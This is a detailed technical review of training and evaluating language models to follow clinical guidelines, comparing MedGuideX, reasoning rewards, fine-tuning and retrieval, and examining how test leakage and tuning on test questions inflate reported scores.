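To test whether the programs were worth building, Shen and colleagues trained a second model on the same patient questions, but with answers and explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote directly from the guideline text. This training improved the base model by 6.5 percentage points on the case reports and 5.6 on the exam. Training on the programs' answers improved it by 8.7 points on the case reports and 6.9 on the exam.

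At least three quarters of the benefit therefore came without running the programs to get the answers. The programs had still helped create the questions that both models shared, so a developer who skipped the programs entirely might do worse. Using them to get the answers gave a small but consistent advantage, which appeared on both tests in all 15 training schedules the researchers tried.

Counterfactual questions were most useful in the supervised stage. Supervised training on both kinds of question together added 2.1 points on the case reports and 3.1 on the exam, more than training on either kind alone. Reinforcement learning on factual questions, with no supervised stage, added 6.2 and 3.7. Combining the two stages added 8.7 and 6.9, but using counterfactual questions for reinforcement learning reduced these gains to 6.0 and 5.6. The researchers chose the final schedule using these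 same two tests, so its scores on them may be slightly inflated.

### Changing one fact in an unfamiliar guideline

The test that came closest to measuring adherence used guidelines that the researchers had kept out of training, though they came from the same collection as the training guidelines. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, wrote 100 cases and two variants of each. One variant changed a fact that should not affect the recommended action, and the other changed a fact that should. Under the kidney rule, for example, changing the patient's eGFR from 24 to 27 should not alter the recommended action, but changing it to 58 should.

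Every model received the relevant guideline passage and all the necessary facts, and answered each version separately.

| Cases answered correctly | Base model | Question-answer training | MedGuideX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 66% | 72% | 74% |
| Variant with the same action | 61% | 67% | 70% |
| Variant with a different action | 49% | 54% | 61% |
| All 300 cases | 58.7% | 64.3% | 68.3% |
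| Both original and same-action variant | 47% | 52% | 59% |
| Both original and different-action variant | 35% | 41% | 51% |

The base model's 58.7% is a small model's score with perfect retrieval, and it is close to the bottom of the range that Chen and colleagues found for larger models given the full guideline. With the guideline text still provided, training added nearly 10 points on guidelines the model had not trained on, so it seems to have learned something general about applying rules. This is evidence for combining retrieval and training in a small model. Every model was given the passage, so the test doesn't show whether MedGuideX retained any of the guidelines it was trained on.

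The pairs are more demanding than single cases. A model that always recommended drug B without reading the eGFR would get the patient with an eGFR of 24 right and the one with 58 wrong. MedGuideX got both versions right in 51 of the 100 pairs where the action should change, compared with 35 for the base model. It still failed on about half of these pairs, which is too often for a system that advises on treatment. It also did better than the base model on pairs where the action should stay the same, even though its counterfactual training had included only changes intended to alter the advice.

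MedGuideX's lead over ordinary question-answer training is less certain. The lead is 12 correct answers out of 300, and the cases come in related groups of three, so a few easy or hard guidelines could account for much of it.

Scores were lower when the model also had to give the right reason. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6.1 Sol, accepted an explanation only if it named the decisive facts, applied the right rule and led to the correct action. They accepted 58.9% and 60.1% of MedGuideX's explanations, compared with 51.8% and 50.2% of the base model's. MedGuideX recommended the right action without adequately justifying it in roughly one case in eleven, for instance by choosing drug B because of the patient's age. The gap was about as large for the base model, so training did not narrow it.

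Medical experts reviewed 50 of GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts on explanations and agreed with 47. GPT-6.1 Sol also chose the actions that counted as correct, but the researchers used these without a similar check. If GPT-6.1 Sol misread a guideline, a model that followed the guideline correctly would have been marked wrong.

### Running the program instead

Once a guideline exists as a program, a hospital could run it directly instead of training a model on its output. Lu and colleagues tested how well small models replace such a program. They gave a model a patient's facts and cancer stage and asked it to choose the applicable treatment scenario from lung cancer guidelines. With only the list of scenarios, the model chose the same scenario as the clinicians' plans for 38.3% of patients. With the guideline's rules for each scenario added, it did so for 59.5%. Code that applied the rules to the same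 facts matched the clinicians' plans for 79.9%.

Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference, and adding nine worked examples lowered its score to 35.4%. This is further evidence that worked examples can distract a model from a rule it has already been given.

Neither team compared a trained model with running code, so we don't know how much of the 20-point gap training like MedGuideX's would close. Code is easier to update, because a developer can change a threshold by editing one line, while MedGuideX would need new training answers and about 49 hours of training. But someone still has to identify the right rule for each patient, and the code has to be correct. Lu and colleagues reviewed their programs by hand before testing them, which would be a much larger job for 2,793 programs.

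### Rewards for reasoning: radiology and cancer guidelines

Shen and colleagues rewarded MedGuideX only for the correct action. They also tried a reward for reasoning, using GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each explanation was consistent with a guideline, but the average score on the four benchmarks fell from 58.9% to 56.2%.

Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, got the opposite result with guidelines on medical imaging. The American College of Radiology rates each type of scan for a given clinical situation as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. The researchers took about 1,800 of these ratings, covering 30 conditions such as headache and low back pain. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on 70% of the ratings and tested it on the rest.

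Their first version earned rewards only for the correct rating and format. A second also received summaries of the studies that the guideline cites. Two further versions kept these summaries and added a reward for reasoning like the guideline's experts. In one, a small language model scored the reasoning. In the other, called MedReason-Embed, the reward came from comparing embeddings:

R = C × (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, mⱼ)

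C is 1 if the rating is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The g are the embeddings of the N sentences in the expert reasoning, and the m are those of the model's sentences. The formula finds each expert sentence's similarity to the closest sentence the model wrote, then averages these similarities. If the experts gave two reasons and the best matches have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is 0.8 for a correct rating and 0 for a wrong one.

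The researchers report a macro F1 score, which counts the three ratings equally, and a weighted F1 score, which counts each rating in proportion to how often it occurs.

| Model | Macro F1, familiar conditions | Weighted F1, familiar conditions | Macro F1, new conditions | Weighted F1, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for rating and format | 33.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| The same, with study summaries | 45.6% | 56.6% | 40.5% | 53.0% |
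| Summaries, reasoning scored by a model | 52.7% | 65.6% | 46.6% | 63.6% |
| Summaries, MedReason-Embed reward | 51.6% | 65.6% | 44.5% | 63.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on ratings | 36.7% | 56.2% | 43.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, not fine-tuned | 47.0% | 53.7% | 51.7% | 60.0% |

Reinforcement learning did not help much by itself. About 64% of the ratings were "usually not appropriate", so a program that always gave that answer would have a weighted F1 of about 50%, well above the first version's 37.1%. Adding the study summaries improved the score most, and the rewards for reasoning added another 6 to 9 points.

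Tziakouri and Menolascina conclude that reinforcement learning outperforms supervised training. This holds for the versions with summaries on conditions seen in training, but the supervised model had learned to give only a rating, without reasoning. On four conditions absent from training, the supervised model had the highest weighted score, partly because it chose the most common rating too often. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B had the best macro score on those conditions without any fine-tuning. Four conditions are too few to rank the methods, but these results give little reason to expect the advantage of reinforcement learning to carry over to new guidelines.

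The two studies' results on rewarding reasoning may differ because they tested different things. In the radiology study, the expert reasoning explained the rating the model had to give. Shen and colleagues rewarded consistency with guidelines but mostly tested diagnosis, where such consistency may not help.

A valid line of reasoning can also differ from the one in the answer key. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) addresses this by comparing the model's reasoning with several plausible paths through a guideline instead of one. Like MedReason-Embed, the method rewards reasoning only when the final answer is correct. Without guideline text in the prompt, Qwen3-14B trained this way scored 82.5% on the cancer questions in *MedGUIDE* and 73.5 on a measure of guideline adherence. Both scores are about three points higher than the next-best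 reinforcement-learning method's in the study.

The model had also trained on *MedGUIDE*, whose answer key is partly out of date, so a high score doesn't guarantee current advice. The reward for reasoning measures how many words two paths share but ignores any word or number of one or two characters, so it treats "eGFR below 30" and "eGFR below 45" as identical. The model loses reward for using the wrong threshold only if it leads to the wrong answer, which for this rule means in patients with an eGFR from 30 to 44.

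## Postoperative advice and electrocardiography: fine-tuning and retrieval compared and combined

In MedGuideX's test on held-out guidelines, every model received the correct passage, so the test couldn't separate what training adds from what retrieval adds. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one model on questions that patients might ask after surgery: baseline, fine-tuned, with retrieval, and with both. *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) compared fine-tuning with retrieval on questions about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, and scored the answers in several ways.

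The combined system had the highest accuracy in the surgical study, but most of its lead over the baseline came from refusing off-topic questions. In the electrocardiography study, the ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers measured success.

### Four versions of Gemini

*Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare AI Systems* (Collaco, Srinivasagam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual argument for a combined system, which is that fine-tuning teaches a model how to reason in a field while retrieval supplies current facts. Prabha and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

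Two clinicians wrote 600 question-answer pairs from public patient-education material, on topics such as pain, surgical drains and wound care. The researchers trained the model on 450 pairs and used the other 150 to choose settings. Their method, like LoRA, trained only small parts added to the model. Twenty passes through the data took 30 to 45 minutes.

For retrieval, the researchers collected about 360 pages from sources such as the NHS, academic hospitals and research papers. The search gave keywords a weight of 60% and similarity of meaning 40%, because exact terms such as "drain output" matter in this field. The system put the 20 best chunks in the prompt, up to about 41,000 tokens in total. With ten chunks, it sometimes missed relevant instructions, and with 30 the prompt sometimes contained conflicting ones. The combined system used the same search with the fine-tuned model.

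The test had 100 routine questions, 20 emergency questions and 30 questions unrelated to surgery. Three clinical experts marked each answer right or wrong without knowing which version had written it, and the majority decided. For an unrelated question, only a refusal or a clear statement that it was out of scope counted as right. The experts also rated completeness and relevance. A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated faithfulness and hallucination by comparing the answers with reference answers.

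| Measure | Baseline | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions answered correctly (120) | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Off-topic questions refused (30) | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All questions (150) | 68.0% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Relevance (0 to 3) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Faithfulness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
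| Hallucination (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Average length in words | 562 | 105 | 113 | 145 |

Most of the source material was advice for patients rather than clinical guidelines. The study therefore measures whether a model gives sound discharge advice. This is related to guideline adherence but easier, since few answers probably depend on combining several facts about one patient.

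### Refusals account for most of the gain

The combined system got 44 more questions right than the baseline, and 30 of those were refusals. The baseline's prompt contained only the question, while the other three versions had instructions on when to refuse and what wording to use. Adding a sentence about when to refuse to the baseline's prompt might have produced much of the improvement without training or retrieval. The 50 emergency and off-topic questions had also appeared word for word in the validation set that the researchers used to choose settings.

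Prabha and colleagues acknowledge this in the published paper. Their January 2026 preprint had described 68.0% and 97.3% as "clinical accuracy", which overstated the medical benefit. The gain was 29.3 percentage points overall but 11.7 on the medical questions alone. Even that smaller gain includes the 20 emergencies, for which the adapted versions had scripted instructions.

The same problem affects the faithfulness scores, which cover all 150 questions. If the judge gave the baseline the lowest mark for each of its 30 off-topic answers and the fine-tuned model the highest mark for each refusal, the baseline averaged about 4.4 on the medical questions and the fine-tuned model about 4.3. The actual marks may have been less extreme, but the reported gain in faithfulness could still come largely from refusals.

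### Different mistakes on the medical questions

We can calculate from the published odds ratios how often each version corrected a baseline error and how often it wrongly answered a medical question that the baseline had answered correctly.

| Version | Baseline errors corrected, out of 18 | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 16 | 9 | 11 |
| Retrieval | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Combined | 17 | 3 | 4 |

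Fine-tuning and retrieval each corrected nearly all of the baseline's errors, but they also made some correct answers wrong. The combined system did better mainly because it introduced fewer new errors.

The two single methods also failed on mostly different questions, which is when combining them should help. They had only three errors in common, so a system that always chose the better of their two answers would have got 117 of the 120 questions right. The combined system got 116.

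Some of these differences may come from the graders, though. Agreement among the three experts (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.68 for retrieval but only 0.41 for the fine-tuned model and 0.45 for the combined system. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers are correct, but that doesn't explain the difference between fine-tuning and retrieval, which had similar accuracy. A borderline answer could count as a new error because one expert's grade changed the majority.

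### What 100% precision means here

Prabha and colleagues also report 100% precision, 96.7% recall and an F1 score of 98.3% for the combined system. These figures sort the answers into four groups:

| | Counted as correct | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | True positive: 116 | False negative: 4 |
| Off-topic question | True negative: 30 | False positive: 0 |

The three scores follow from these counts:

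precision = 116 / (116 + 0) = 100%

recall = 116 / (116 + 4) = 96.7%

F1 = 2 × 116 / (2 × 116 + 0 + 4) = 98.3%

Precision was 100% even though four medical answers were wrong, because this scheme counts wrong medical answers as false negatives, which don't affect precision. A model that got half of the medical questions wrong and refused every off-topic one would also have a precision of 60 / (60 + 0), or 100%. The fine-tuned model reached 100% as well, for the same reason.

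Precision therefore shows only that the system refused all 30 off-topic questions, which is a small sample for a safety claim. A model that wrongly answered 10% of such questions would have about a 4% chance of refusing all 30 (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The researchers had also used these questions during development, so new ones might be harder to recognise. Recall is more informative about medical advice because it is the accuracy on the 120 medical questions.

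### Is the combined system's lead significant?

On the medical questions, the combined system was the only version significantly better than the baseline (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons). It was not significantly better than fine-tuning alone (p = 0.58) or retrieval alone (p = 0.25).

On all 150 questions, the combined system's lead over retrieval was just significant (p = 0.046). The test considers only questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, and the combined system was right on all nine of these. Six were medical questions and three were off-topic questions that called for a refusal, so the result depends on those three. The combined system's lead over fine-tuning was still not significant.

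The researchers repeated the analysis on the 93 questions where all three experts agreed about every version. The combined system scored 97.8%, leading fine-tuning (95.7%) and retrieval (94.6%) by two and three questions. The differences among the three were not significant, but all three clearly beat the baseline's 63.4%.

A test with 120 medical questions can easily miss an advantage of five percentage points, so this result doesn't show that the methods are equally good. But this result and the study of digestive bleeding in Giuffrè's thesis, where combining the methods brought no improvement, give little support to the idea that a combined system is generally more accurate than the better single method.

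### Readability

Advice for patients also has to be easy to read. Health organisations recommend writing it at the level of American school grades six to eight, or ages 11 to 14. The researchers estimated the level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word is at about a grade 8 reading level. Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word is at about grade 11.

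| Questions | Baseline | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 10.6 |
| 100 routine questions | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 10.5 |

The replies from all four versions were too difficult to read on average, and across all questions the adapted versions' replies were harder than the baseline's. Prabha and colleagues attribute part of the added difficulty to standard safety wording in the replies to emergencies and off-topic questions. When they removed those questions, the combined system's gap of 0.9 grades from the baseline disappeared, while the fine-tuned model's gap fell from 1.6 grades to 1.0 and the retrieval system's from 2.1 to 1.7.

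However, the safety wording was no harder to read than the adapted models' other answers. Without it, the average grade for fine-tuning and retrieval rose slightly. The gap narrowed because the baseline's replies to the 50 removed questions were unusually simple, at about grade 8 judging by the averages, while the adapted versions' replies were at about grade 11. Part of that difference comes from the scripted wording, and part may come from the baseline answering easy questions about other subjects.

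On routine questions, the combined system's answers were significantly easier to read than those of either single method. This is better evidence of an advantage than the system's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that combining the methods was necessary. The prompts' effects on readability were not tested separately, and a simple instruction to use short sentences might help any of the four versions. The readability formula also doesn't measure whether a patient would understand the advice, and no patients took part.

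### Electrocardiography: the set-up

Ahrens and colleagues worked with the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which a hospital can run on its own computers. They used Llama 3.3 70B to generate question-answer pairs from the electrocardiography literature. They fine-tuned both versions on these pairs with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the fixed weights to save memory. They stopped after two passes through the data because the validation loss had begun to rise, a sign of overfitting that also appeared in the hepatitis C experiment.

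The retrieval systems searched the same documents. The search found 20 chunks of about 1,024 tokens each, and a reranking model chose the best five. On multiple-choice questions that an expert had checked, the 8B model scored 82.0% with five chunks straight from the search and 85.0% with the five chosen by reranking.

The comparison model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used without the documents or any further training. The researchers did not test a system that combined fine-tuning with retrieval. They suggest testing one, but warn that a fine-tuned model may need different training to make good use of retrieved text.

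### Four measures, different winners

The researchers evaluated the models using multiple-choice questions, similarity to a reference answer, a judge model and a human expert. The table gives accuracy on the 534 checked multiple-choice questions and ROUGE-1, a similarity score that counts words shared with the reference answer. It also gives ranks from the judge and the expert, where 1 is best and models tie if the difference could be due to chance. The expert's rank is the median from two sets of questions.

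| Model | Multiple choice | ROUGE-1 | Judge rank | Expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 0.43 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 70B, retrieval | 86.5% | 0.26 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, retrieval | 85.0% | 0.35 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 0.41 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.7% | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 70B, baseline | 81.5% | 0.39 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 8B, baseline | 73.0% | 0.35 | 7 | 5.5 |

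The expert rated Claude and both retrieval systems above both fine-tuned models. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice results would instead fine-tune the 70B model and see little reason to use Claude.

Llama 3.3 wrote the multiple-choice questions from the same literature as the training pairs, so the test favours models that have learned what that literature contains. It also wrote the wrong options, some of which may be too easy to rule out. The test is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the models facts about electrocardiography, but a doctor asking for an explanation would not give the model a list of options.

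The similarity scores mostly reflect style. ROUGE-1 combines recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, with precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. The 70B model with retrieval had the highest recall of all seven models (0.55) but a precision of only 0.17, because its answers surrounded the reference wording with much other text. The fine-tuned models had the two lowest recall scores but scored highest overall because they had learned to write short answers like the references.

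If the reference has 20 words, a 20-word answer that shares nine of them has a precision, recall and combined score of 0.45. A 60-word answer that shares 11 has a recall of 0.55 but a precision of 0.18, so its combined score is 0.28, even though it may contain everything the doctor needs. Patel and colleagues therefore warn against treating text similarity as a measure of clinical correctness.

### The judge and the cardiologist

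DeepSeek-R1 marked answers to 417 open questions as correct or incorrect, given the text from which Llama had written each question. Claude answered the most questions correctly. Fine-tuning the 8B model gave it about 50 more correct answers than its baseline, a gain of 12 percentage points, and retrieval helped it about as much.

The judge was probably too strict. A human expert checked 20 of its verdicts on one fine-tuned model and agreed with all 13 that marked an answer correct. Of the seven answers the judge had marked wrong, the expert considered three correct and one partly correct. If the judge is more likely to reject correct answers when their wording differs from the source, it would underrate Claude and the untrained models. Claude's lead could then be larger than it appears, but 20 answers from one model are too few to tell.

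An experienced cardiologist wrote ten factual questions and 40 that were more complex, asking for lists or relationships between findings. On the factual questions, Claude and the 8B model with retrieval got all ten right, and the 70B model with retrieval gave one incomplete answer. The fine-tuned models did as well as their baselines or better, and none of their answers was completely wrong.

On the complex questions, fine-tuning made both models slightly worse and increased the number of completely wrong answers. Retrieval brought the 8B model up to the level of the 70B baseline, which was statistically tied with Claude. Ahrens and colleagues think the training pairs were too simple and too similar, so the models learned to answer brief factual questions and did less well on a different kind. Their results fit this explanation, but one person's 40 questions aren't enough to establish it.

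The expert's ratings are closest to what a doctor would want to know, but they cover the fewest questions. Multiple choice covers far more questions but tests a narrower skill, and averaging the two does not solve this problem. The researchers rank the fine-tuned 70B model first overall, using the median of its ranks on the four measures. Claude would rank first if they left out text similarity, the measure with the weakest connection to correctness.

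### Results in common, and a missing test

In both studies, fine-tuning and retrieval improved on the baseline by most measures, and neither was consistently better. In the postoperative study, their medical accuracy differed by one question out of 120. In the electrocardiography study, retrieval did better on the expert's questions, and fine-tuning did better on questions that resembled its training data. Fine-tuning also made answers shorter in both studies, which can raise or lower a score depending on the measure.

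Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither gave the models a detailed patient case in which one laboratory value determines the treatment. Neither tested topics absent from the training material, so they don't show whether a fine-tuned model would handle a new operation or a newly described heart rhythm disorder.

Neither team revised the advice after training, a change that could make a combined system's training conflict with the new passages it retrieves. In the experiment by Prabha and colleagues, the two should rarely have disagreed, because the clinicians wrote the training answers from the same material that the system searched. The team could test for such a conflict by changing one sentence in the document collection, for example on how long to avoid heavy lifting, and asking the question again without retraining the model.

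## When examples and test questions share a source

In the electrocardiography study, the fine-tuned 70B model did best on multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the same literature as the fine-tuning data. It lost that lead when a cardiologist wrote the questions. One possible reason is leakage, where a system gets information about the test answers that it would not have in real use. Leakage can inflate any method's score, but worked examples and fine-tuning are more prone to it than retrieval because they depend on solved questions, which often come from the same guideline, author or hospital as the test.

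### How test answers reach a system

Suppose a test question describes the 71-year-old woman with an eGFR of 24, and the correct answer is drug B. The simplest form of leakage is a copy of this question in the training data, perhaps lightly reworded. Copies can also end up among the questions developers use to choose settings, as happened with the 50 emergency and off-topic questions in the postoperative study.

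A different question about the same recommendation is harder to notice. A training case about a 58-year-old man with an eGFR of 19 shares few words with the test question, but its answer is also drug B. A model could learn from it that patients with this condition and poor kidney function get drug B, without learning the threshold.

A shared source is more likely to matter when examples are selected dynamically. If one of 100 stored examples concerns the same recommendation as the test question, five randomly chosen examples will include it 5% of the time, while a similarity search may find it nearly every time. A large advantage for similar examples over random ones is therefore a reason to check the store for examples closely related to the test questions. In Medprompt, the advantage was only 1.1 points.

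Leakage can also occur when one language model writes both the training items and the test. The model is likely to pick out the same facts from a passage both times and phrase them similarly. It may also misread a rule the same way, in which case the test rewards a system for repeating a mistake it learned from the training items and penalizes a system that follows the guideline.

Developers can leak information without giving the system any answers. If they try many settings on the test questions and report the best result, that result is partly due to luck, which won't carry over to new questions.

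Finally, the test may have been online when the model's developer collected its original training data. Test questions can also reach a developer before they are published. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, describe a dataset that was released after the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 models was collected, but later versions of those models still did notably well on it. The dataset's creators had tested it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those queries to update its models. A hospital that sends its test questions to a commercial model should check whether the provider may train on them.

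### Why guideline text in the prompt is different

Guideline text in the prompt often contains the answer to the test question, but this isn't leakage if real users will have the same text. A doctor asking about the woman with an eGFR of 24 would use a system that can search the current guideline, and the model would still have to apply the rule to her. A stored copy of her case with the answer "drug B" is leakage, because the system would not already have the answer for a new patient.

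When researchers select the correct passage by hand, they use information about the answer that would not be available to a search system. The resulting test fairly measures how well a model applies a rule, but it overstates how well a complete system would work. Shen and colleagues used their held-out guidelines for the first purpose. If a hospital keeps a bank of questions that its specialists have already answered, and doctors often repeat those questions, a realistic test should include some repeats, in about the proportion that occurs in practice.

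### A worked example

A developer writes four questions about each of the 50 recommendations in a guideline. The developer shuffles the 200 questions and uses 100 as stored examples and 100 as test questions. For each test question, the system finds the most similar stored examples and puts them in the prompt.

Each test question has three siblings, meaning the other questions about its recommendation. The examples cover the recommendation unless all three siblings also landed in the test half. The probability of that is

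(99/199) × (98/198) × (97/197) ≈ 0.12

so about 88% of the test questions share a recommendation with at least one example. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time on covered recommendations and 60% of the time on the others. The test then reports

0.88 × 90% + 0.12 × 60% ≈ 86%

If the expert body publishes new recommendations, the system will answer only 60% of the questions about them correctly, because no example covers them.

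The developer could instead use 25 of the recommendations only for examples and the other 25 only for test questions. This doesn't change the number of examples or test questions.

| Split | Test questions with a covered recommendation | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on new recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88% | 86% | 60% |
| By recommendation | 0% | 60% | 60% |

The choice of split can also change which method appears best. If retrieval is right 80% of the time, whether or not the recommendation appears in the examples, it scores lower than the examples under the random split and 20 points higher under the split by recommendation.

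If the hospital stores an example for every recommendation and the guideline never changes, 90% of the answers its doctors get will be correct, and both splits understate this. Reporting accuracy separately for covered and uncovered recommendations is more useful. A hospital that expects 30% of its questions to concern uncovered recommendations can then calculate its own accuracy as 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%.

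The overlap grows with the number of questions per recommendation, m, and with the share of questions used for training or examples, t. For a large set of questions, the covered share of the test is approximately

1 − (1 − t)^(m − 1)

If questions are split at random, a test question may come from the same recommendation as one or more of the examples. The chance of this is 50% with two questions per recommendation and half of all questions used as examples. It rises to 99% with four questions per recommendation and 80% used for training, a common proportion in machine learning.

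Splitting by recommendation has a cost, because a model that misunderstands a rule tends to get all the questions about it wrong. If the correlation between two answers on the same recommendation is 0.5, the 100 test questions carry only as much information as

100 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 40

independent ones. The margin of error around a score of 60% is then about 15 points in either direction, instead of 10. Writing one question on each of 100 recommendations would be a better test than writing four on each of 25.

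### Settings chosen on the test questions

Three of the studies described earlier chose some of their settings on questions that also appear in their results.

In the 2025 hepatitis C study, Giuffrè and colleagues tested 27 combinations of three ways to divide the guideline and nine chunk counts on the same 15 questions that the experts later graded. If all 27 were equally good, each with a 70% chance of answering any given question correctly, and their errors were independent, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one would get 14 or more of the 15 right by luck.

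The actual risk was smaller because similar settings make similar errors, and because the researchers chose between settings by similarity to reference texts rather than by the experts' verdicts. Retrieving paragraphs also led by a wide margin. But the hepatologists wrote each question to target information in one or more paragraphs of the guideline, which may have favoured a system that retrieves paragraphs.

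The team used the same 15 questions to choose temperature and top-p, two settings that control how much a model's wording varies. Retrieval's only special advantage came from the choice of chunks, because the team tested 11 values of each setting on all four versions of GPT-4 Turbo, including the baseline.

The 25 simulated patients are a cleaner test because the researchers used the same settings for them without further adjustment. Retrieving ten paragraphs still scored 52 percentage points higher than the baseline and ten points higher than the fine-tuned model. Tuning the settings on the test questions therefore can't explain the benefit of retrieval, although it may have increased the lead over the fine-tuned model when both were tested on the 15 questions.

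In the electrocardiography study, Ahrens and colleagues compared 12 versions of their search by multiple-choice accuracy, then reported the best one's accuracy on the same questions. On the 534 questions that an expert had checked, the chosen version scored 85.0%, the next best 83.9% and the worst 76.2%. Because the top two were so close, choosing the best one probably inflated the result by about a point at most. The researchers also tried several training settings for the fine-tuned models, but they didn't simply report the highest score. The 70B model in their main results scored 88.2% on these questions, while another version scored 89.7%.

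Shen and colleagues chose MedGuideX's training schedule using the licensing exam and the case reports. The larger model gained 6.9 and 8.7 points on those two tests, but only 3.6 and 3.0 on the abdominal pain and emergency records, which weren't used to choose the schedule. The difference isn't a measure of leakage, because the training may suit the first two tests better. Still, the gains on the other two are the safer guide to how the model would do on a new test. The researchers later chose which saved version of the model to keep using a separate set of guidelines that appeared in neither the training data nor the final test.

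Staniek and colleagues avoided the problem in their intensive-care study by choosing settings on a validation set.

### Training data and tests from one source

The studies also differ in what they kept apart when they separated training material from the test.

| Study | Kept apart | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C, 2024 | Questions | Guideline |
| Hepatitis C, 2025 | Questions | Guideline |
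| Electrocardiography | Questions | Documents, question-writing model |
| Intensive care | Patients | Rules, hospital, text template |
| MedGuideX, held-out guidelines | Guideline documents | Collection, developer of the question-writing models |

In the 2024 hepatitis C study, the 54 solved questions used as examples came from the same guideline as the 20 test questions, so some could have covered a tested recommendation. Any overlap did not inflate the result, because the examples did not improve it. Overlap would matter in a follow-up that gave the examples to a model without the guideline. The researchers would then have to make sure that no example covered a tested recommendation, or they could mistake answers taken directly from the examples for a general benefit of examples.

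In the 2025 study, none of the question-answer pairs used for fine-tuning repeated a test question, but together they should have covered every recommendation in the test. This is reasonable for a hospital that wants a model for this one guideline. The comparison with retrieval is also fair in this respect, because the retrieval system had access to the same text. However, the fine-tuned model's accuracy of 72% to 77% doesn't show how it would do on a guideline it had not trained on.

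The electrocardiography study is more vulnerable to this problem. Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the training questions and the multiple-choice test, and the researchers split the training pairs within each document, using 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. If a document yields four questions about each fact, then by the formula above, about 99% of the test questions have another question about the same fact in the training set.

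The training set also contained duplicate questions. Ahrens and colleagues removed them for one version of the 8B model, but its score on the checked questions fell from 83.0% to 81.5%, so they kept the duplicates. The duplicates show that Llama sometimes generated the same question more than once, which makes it more likely that near-copies ended up on both sides of the split, though duplicates within the training set alone are not leakage.

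Leakage is only one possible explanation for the fine-tuned models' weaker results on the cardiologist's 40 complex questions. Those questions were also harder to read than the training data, with an average Flesch score of 21.9 against 30.3 (lower means harder). The fine-tuned models still did well on the cardiologist's ten factual questions, which leakage alone would not explain.

The overlap also makes the multiple-choice results a fairer comparison of fine-tuning with retrieval than of either with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fine-tuned and retrieval versions both had access to the source documents, while Claude and the baselines did not.

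Staniek and colleagues tested their model on unseen patients, so it could not recognise someone's earlier measurements. The rules were deliberately the same for everyone, because the aim was to learn a fixed scoring system. However, all the patients came from one Boston hospital, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the model on other databases. The same program wrote the training texts and the reference answers, so if it applied a threshold wrongly, a model that copied the error would score 100%.

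For MedGuideX, Shen and colleagues trained on neither the benchmarks' own training questions nor the documents used for the held-out test. This is the strictest separation among the five studies, although two documents can give the same advice. The CDC supplied 607 of the 841 training guidelines, and it may repeat a recommendation, such as one about a vaccine, in several publications. This overlap probably had little effect on the held-out test, because every model received the relevant passage anyway.

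A shared writing style is harder to rule out. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations used in training, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the held-out cases and chose the correct actions. If the two models interpret guidelines similarly, training on GPT-5.4's explanations could help a model match GPT-6.1 Sol's answers. That might account for part of the gain over the base model, but it can't easily explain MedGuideX's four-point lead over ordinary question-answer training, because GPT-5.4 wrote the training text for both.

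### How much leakage can add

Researchers have measured the effect of leakage most directly by causing it on purpose. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, gave small models further training on progressively more revealing material. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

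| Further training | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| None | 43.0% |
| MMLU's training set | 51.6% |
| Training sets of all the benchmarks | 52.2% |
| The same, with the test's prompts | 56.0% |
| The same, with the test questions and answers | 96.3% |

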